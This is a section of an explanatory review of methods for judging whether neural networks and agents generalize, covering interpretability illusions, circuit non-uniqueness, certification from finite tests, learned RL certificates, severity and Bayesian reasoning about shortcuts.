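Researchers often make a network easier to understand by simplifying its activations, for example by keeping only the few directions along which they vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the simplified network still behaves like the original on new inputs. They trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. Before simplification, the transformers were almost perfect on new arrangements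 of brackets and about 75% accurate on more deeply nested strings.

The researchers simplified the vectors that the second layer uses to match positions. On familiar arrangements, four dimensions were enough to reproduce nearly all of the original network's predictions. On new arrangements, the simplified network's predictions differed considerably from the original's, so an evaluator who relied on it would have predicted failures that didn't happen.

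Another simplification made each position attend only to its single best match. It behaved like the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it scored slightly higher and so overestimated the original's performance. An explanation that passed one out-of-distribution test could therefore still fail another.

Friedman and colleagues found the same problem in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java programs. Simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for one attention head that seemed to copy names from earlier in the program. With that head simplified, the model agreed with the original 75% of the time on repeated names in Java and as little as 61% of the time in other languages. More deeply nested Java showed no visible gap, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to which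 bracket is correct.

Friedman and colleagues computed their main simplifications from familiar data only. They acknowledge that including unusual inputs might narrow the gap, although a feature that matters only in rare cases could still be too weak to survive simplification. An evaluator can compare the simplified network with the original on new inputs without knowing the right answers, but this requires running the original on those inputs, so there is no longer any need to predict its behaviour on them.

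### Several explanations for one network

The two-lamp junction, where the agent turns right if exactly one lamp is lit, is the standard logic problem XOR. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to solve it, then searched exhaustively for explanations that meet the field's usual criteria.

The researchers found 85 circuits that each got every answer right when run without the rest of the network. On average, each circuit could be read as a sequence of simple logical steps in about 536 ways, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for units that matched their steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

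Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Training a network on several logic problems at once reduced the number of explanations but still left more than one. In part of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits.

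Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it helps people predict and control the system. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, posit different underlying quantities but give the same predictions. This reply works when the competing explanations give the same predictions for the new conditions, but otherwise the evaluator doesn't know which prediction to trust, and a further test on familiar inputs won't help if both explanations pass it.

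XOR is also an unusually weak constraint, because it has only four input combinations apart from random noise. The experiment with several logic problems suggests that a richer task would rule out more candidates. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show that it does.

### Equal outputs from differently organized networks

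In the bracket experiments, models with equal scores on familiar strings gave different answers on other strings. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that give the same output for every input but differ internally. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Both produce the same picture of a skull, which shows their output for every possible input.

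One network that draws a skull came from Picbreeder, a website where users bred pictures by repeatedly choosing which ones would have slightly altered offspring. It uses the same internal features for both halves of the skull, and changing a single weight can widen the mouth or close one eye. The researchers trained the other network in the conventional way to copy the finished picture. Its internal features are disorganized and show no left-right symmetry until the final layer, and changing any one weight distorts the skull.

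Kumar and colleagues argue that this disorder may make large models worse at generalizing where training data are sparse. Their skull example can't show this, because neither network fails on any input. For a frozen agent, a disordered internal structure is not in itself evidence of bad behaviour. It could matter for an agent that continues to learn, since every update changes its weights. But Picbreeder users could choose only among altered copies, which favoured networks whose output changes sensibly when they are altered. The comparison may therefore reveal more about breeding than about how conventionally trained networks learn.

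The paper's evidence from language models is suggestive but limited. In all three trials of each question, GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but wrongly gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. It may have had separate mechanisms for adding different things, or one mechanism that was sensitive to the wording.

### What an explanation has to predict

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, set three standards that claims about a network's internals should meet before evaluators rely on them. A claim is falsifiable if some test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism again in repeated runs and under small changes. It is predictive if it specifies what the model will do in conditions that the researchers did not use to find the mechanism. They judged four families of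 methods:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders, which describe activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks, which make a model answer by way of concepts labelled by experts | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention maps | no | no | no |
| Probes | maybe | yes | maybe |

No family meets all three standards. Lee and colleagues cite one failure, in which a sparse-autoencoder feature for refusing requests, found in chat conversations, did not carry over to ordinary web text. The ratings are brief judgements about whole families, though, and individual studies can do better. Given the bracket experiment, rating attention maps as not predictive seems too harsh, at least for small networks with known candidate rules.

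Lee and colleagues illustrate the standards with an imaginary translation model that turns "the doctor" into the masculine Spanish "el doctor". In the example, every doctor in the training data is male, every male is a doctor, and one unit causes the masculine form. The unit may respond to doctors, in which case the model infers gender from profession, or it may respond to males. Patching on the training sentences would give the same result either way. A sentence about a male nurse would activate the unit only if it responds to males, so an out-of-regime test can decide between the two explanations.

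Some researchers have made such predictions successfully for language models. According to Li and colleagues, a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues found that internal features with a causal role on familiar inputs predicted errors under changed conditions better than features without one. Li and colleagues also describe a 2026 study in which Gurnee and colleagues inspected a model's attention patterns, proposed a specific way it could fail, and used this analysis to choose an unusual input, built like a visual illusion, that confirmed the failure.

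## What each kind of evidence can establish

A claim that an agent generalizes covers more cases than anyone can test. An agent may solve a thousand mazes, but it doesn't follow logically that it will solve the next one. Every method therefore needs an assumption that links the tested cases to the untested ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as

M ∧ A → I,

where the measurement M and the assumptions A together imply the inference I. For ImageNet, they find that the evidence supports extending the ranking of models to other image benchmarks, but not their absolute error rates.

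*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names two conditions for a benchmark score to indicate broader generalization: the model must not have trained on the benchmark's data, and it must have learned the intended concepts. But an evaluator who assumes the second condition is assuming much of what they wanted to find out.

### The linking assumptions

Evaluation on a random split assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the test cases and that the agent has not trained on the test cases. Contamination violates the second assumption, and the only visible sign is a higher score. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, examines how much an evaluator can still learn when this happens. If the evaluator sees only outputs on test cases the model may have trained on, accurate evaluation is possible only when a small number of distinct cases make up nearly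 all of the distribution. The test set can then contain almost everything users will ask, so a memorized answer is as useful to them as any other. Talwar's example is a transit agency's chatbot, which has to give the price of a monthly pass even if that question appears throughout its training data. Randomly generated mazes are the opposite case, because users will almost never meet a maze from the test set. For some kinds of rule, the evaluator can learn more by also querying the model on fresh cases, even without knowing the right answers.

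An out-of-regime test relies on the agent following the same rule across the whole range of the varied factor. An average can hide cases where the agent doesn't, as Salaudeen and colleagues found with chest X-rays from a new hospital system.

Predictions from ability profiles depend on the agent's abilities being stable and the tasks' demands being scored correctly. A language model might remember what it needs in every short test task but fail to do so once a longer task fills the space for its notes. The profile would then wrongly predict success on long tasks, and the results from the short ones would not reveal the error.

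Analyzing a network's internals helps predict its behavior on new inputs only if the network still uses the same mechanism on them. A network can switch to a leftover heuristic on unfamiliar inputs, as some of the bracket models did, and analyzing familiar inputs does not reveal this.

### When finite tests can certify a capability

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, ask when a limited number of tests can justify a claim about a whole family of tasks. They define three terms:

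- A task is a probability distribution over items, such as mazes or prompts, together with a rule for judging the model's response.
- A capability is any quantity that depends only on the model's responses across the whole family, such as its average error in each environment or its error in the worst one. Unlike a competency, it summarizes behaviour without assuming an underlying ability.
- An evaluation protocol chooses finitely many items, possibly in light of earlier responses, and estimates the capability from the results.

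A protocol succeeds if, for every model in a stated class, its estimate is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. The evaluator knows the task family exactly but can't look inside the model.

With one environment, this is the familiar hold-out guarantee, which needs no assumptions about the model. The main theorem extends it to m environments. Suppose m customers each have their own distribution of mazes, p₁ to p_m. If no two customers share any mazes, the evaluator can do little better than test each customer's mazes separately, which takes on the order of m/ε² tests. If the distributions overlap, a single sample can serve everyone. The evaluator draws mazes from a shared distribution q and, for customer i, multiplies the error on each maze z by p_i(z)/q(z), so that mazes common for that customer count for more. The number of tests needed is then at most on the order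 of

(1 + V) · log(m/δ) / ε².

For each customer i, we average (p_i(z)/q(z) − 1)² over mazes z drawn from q. The χ²-radius V is the largest of these averages, with q chosen to make that maximum as small as possible.

For example, suppose each of 100 customers uses a different half of one pool of mazes. If q covers the pool evenly, every maze has a weight of 2 or 0 for each customer, so V is at most 1 and the factor 1 + V is at most 2. If the customers share no mazes, V is 99 and the factor is 100.

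The theorem lets an evaluator make claims about many known mixtures of cases at once. It requires q to cover every maze that any customer might have, so it gives no guarantee for a customer whose mazes contain a feature that nobody included in the family. Wu and colleagues also prove that the dependence on V is unavoidable, but only for protocols that satisfy an overlap condition. Roughly, the condition is that no environment puts far more probability than the protocol does on very rare items. They leave open whether the result holds without this condition.

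The negative result concerns claims that a model follows a rule without exception, or with at most a certain number of errors. Suppose the inputs are strings of n bits, so there are 2ⁿ of them. One model makes no errors. Another is identical except that it fails on an unbroken run of 2M + 1 inputs, starting at a random place. A small logic circuit can behave like the second model, since it only has to check whether the input lies between two numbers. If the evaluator makes T tests and

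T · (2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ / 4,

the tests miss the run entirely at least three-quarters of the time, and the two models then look the same. No protocol with so few tests can reliably estimate the number of errors to within M for every circuit of that size.

With 40-bit inputs, there are about 1.1 trillion cases. A million random tests would usually miss a run of 275,000 errors. Those errors are only one case in four million, so a user who meets cases at random will rarely encounter one. They matter if a change of conditions makes those cases common, or if someone searches for them.

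The proof covers the worst case among all small circuits, and training may rarely produce a network that fails in such an arbitrary place. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks but don't prove any. They also describe a class of models, parity rules, for which a few tests are enough. A parity rule outputs whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1, and any two different parity rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If an evaluator already knows that a model follows some parity rule, the chance that a wrong one passes 20 random tests is less than one in a million. Knowing which rules an agent could be following can therefore replace an enormous number of tests, and knowledge of its training or internals could help most by narrowing down those rules.

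### Certificates for families of related tasks

*Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal, 2026) restricts the tasks instead of the models. In each family of tasks, an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding unsafe states, and every task differs from the one before by a fixed shift of the start, the goal or both. In one family, a simulated car has to drive around an obstacle to a goal, and the start and goal both move one unit left from each task to the next.

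A certificate is a function C(s, i) that gives a number for each state s in task i. It has to meet four conditions on a set of demonstrations:

1. C is zero or more at every safe state along a demonstration.
2. C falls by at least some fixed amount at every step until the agent reaches the goal.
3. C is lower in each task than in the one before it.
4. C is negative at every unsafe state.

If C starts at 10 and falls by at least 0.5 per step without going below zero, the path reaches the goal in at most 20 steps. The paper uses this idea to prove that every demonstration with a valid certificate reaches its goal safely.

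The researchers used a planning program to produce successful and crashed paths for the first five car tasks, then trained a network to meet the conditions by penalizing violations. They ran agents on the next 15 tasks and measured the percentage of states at which each agent violated a condition. For two simulated robot arms, they used four training tasks and six test tasks. Across ten training algorithms, agents with fewer violations generally solved more of the new tasks. Some algorithms designed for generalization consistently had few violations when there was no obstacle. With obstacles, even these did poorly, and some runs had violations at more than 90% of states.

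The theorem covers only the demonstrations, and even there Subramanian and colleagues describe no formal check that the trained network meets its conditions. On new tasks, the certificate has to extrapolate. C must fall from task to task without going below zero, so a network that kept lowering it at the rate of the first five tasks would eventually mark safe progress as a violation. The correlation with success is also partly built in, because every step after a collision counts as a violation. The evaluator has to run the agents on the new tasks anyway, so it would be simpler to count how many they solve. The advantage of the certificate is that it can show the step at which an agent stopped making progress.

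The method can distinguish the intended rule from a shortcut only if the two lead to different results on the task family. When the start and the goal move together and there is no obstacle, an agent that ignores the goal's location and repeats the same movements from any starting point will still reach the goal every time, so the certificate would not reveal the shortcut. A family in which only the goal moves would reveal it, and the researchers included one.

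### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues in *Severe Testing* (2025) that data support a claim only if they agree with it and the test would probably have given a worse result had the claim been false. The severity of a test is the probability of that worse result.

Severity depends on the claim as well as the test. In Mayo's example, 100 measurements of water temperature average 152 degrees Fahrenheit, with a standard error of 1 degree. The claim that the true mean is above 150 passes with a severity of about 0.98. The severity is 0.84 for "above 151" and only 0.16 for "above 153".

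If an agent solves 870 of 1,000 random mazes, the claim that its true success rate is above 85% passes with a severity of about 0.96. But the result hardly tests whether the agent explores systematically, because a wall-follower would probably have scored at least as well.

Severity gives a way to compare how well the methods separate the intended rule from a shortcut:

- A random split has almost no severity against any shortcut that works on nearly all training-like cases, however many cases it contains.
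- An out-of-regime test can be very severe, but only against shortcuts that fail when the chosen factor changes.
- An ability profile is only as severe as the new tasks used to check its predictions. If none of them contains a loop, they can't expose a wall-follower.
- Internal analysis is severe if it would probably have come up empty in a network that uses the shortcut. Researchers can measure this by running the same analysis on a network they have trained to use the shortcut. When Habibi and colleagues did so, their check still passed the shortcut model on 59% of examples.

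Severity also depends on how the evaluator chose which results to report. Suppose a shortcut agent has a 10% chance of passing any one out-of-regime test. If a developer runs 20 independent tests, the agent has an 88% chance of passing at least one. A developer who publishes only a passed test has therefore not tested the agent severely, even if that test would have been severe on its own.

### A Bayesian example

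Bayesian reasoning shows how several pieces of evidence combine. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that an agent follows the intended rule or one particular shortcut. Each result multiplies the odds in favour of the intended rule by

P(result if the agent follows the intended rule) / P(result if it follows the shortcut).

| Result | Probability under intended rule | Probability under shortcut | Belief in intended rule afterwards |
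|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the random split | 98% | 95% | 51% |
| Passes an out-of-regime test | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Analysis finds the expected mechanism | 70% | 30% | 96% |

Passing the random split barely changes the evaluator's belief, because both kinds of agent nearly always pass it. Passing the out-of-regime test multiplies the odds by 9, and failing it would have divided them by about 9, lowering the belief from 51% to about 10%. The mechanism finding multiplies the odds by 2.3.

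This calculation assumes the three results are independent once we know which rule the agent follows, which may not be true. If the test mazes and the mazes used for the internal analysis share a telltale floor tile, a shortcut agent that uses the tile could pass the test and also contain a unit that looks like the expected mechanism. If 60% of the shortcut agents that pass the test contain such a unit, instead of 30%, finding one raises the belief only from 90% to about 92%. At 70%, the finding doesn't change the belief. At 10%, it raises the belief to 98%, so an internal analysis is especially valuable when it catches shortcuts that the test misses.

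The example also assumes only two possible rules. Mayo objects to this kind of comparison in general. A single white swan overwhelmingly favours "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but it hardly tests the 90% figure. In the maze example, suppose the evaluator gives the intended rule 50%, the known shortcut 40% and some unknown shortcut 10%, and the unknown shortcut passes each test as often as the intended rule does. The same three results then raise the evaluator's belief in the intended rule to 81% instead of 96%, and more tests of these kinds could not raise it above 83%.

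Mayo's other objection is that the ratio of probabilities ignores how the evaluator selected the test. A Bayesian can reply by using the probability of passing at least one of 20 tests instead of the probability of passing this one. The belief then rises from 50% to only about 53%. This works if the developer discloses the other 19 tests, which Mayo's approach also requires. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) argue in *A Bayesian perspective on severity* that Bayesians can account for severity through specific, risky predictions, which make a test more informative on average. The two sides disagree about the foundations of statistics, but both would tell an evaluator to write down in advance a result that the shortcut would be unlikely to produce.

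In practice, evaluators rarely know these probabilities. They could estimate them by training many agents, grouping them by the rule they follow, and counting how often each group passes. Li and colleagues came close to this with their bracket models, but few developers could afford to train hundreds of copies of a large model.

### The methods compared

Outsiders can run the first three methods below on a commercial model, but structural analysis usually needs the developer's cooperation or published weights.

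| Method | Claim supported | Access needed | Cost | Typical false pass | Typical false failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Average success on more cases of the same kind | Outputs on unseen cases | Low | A shortcut that works on nearly all such cases | Faulty answer key |
| Out-of-regime test | Success when a named factor changes within the tested range | Outputs and knowledge of the training data | Moderate, or high with a second trained agent | A shortcut that also works in the new regime | Harder cases or an unfamiliar format |
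| Ability profile | Success on new mixtures of rated demands | Outputs on many rated tasks | Moderate to high | The new task has a demand that nobody rated | The harness hides an ability |
| Structural analysis | A certain mechanism produces the behaviour on the inputs studied | Activations, and often weights | High | Another mechanism takes over on new inputs | The network carries out the rule in an unexpected form |
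| Learned certificate | Steady progress on the tested members of a task family | States the agent visits, plus demonstrations | Moderate | A shortcut that works across the family | A safe detour that the demonstrations never took |
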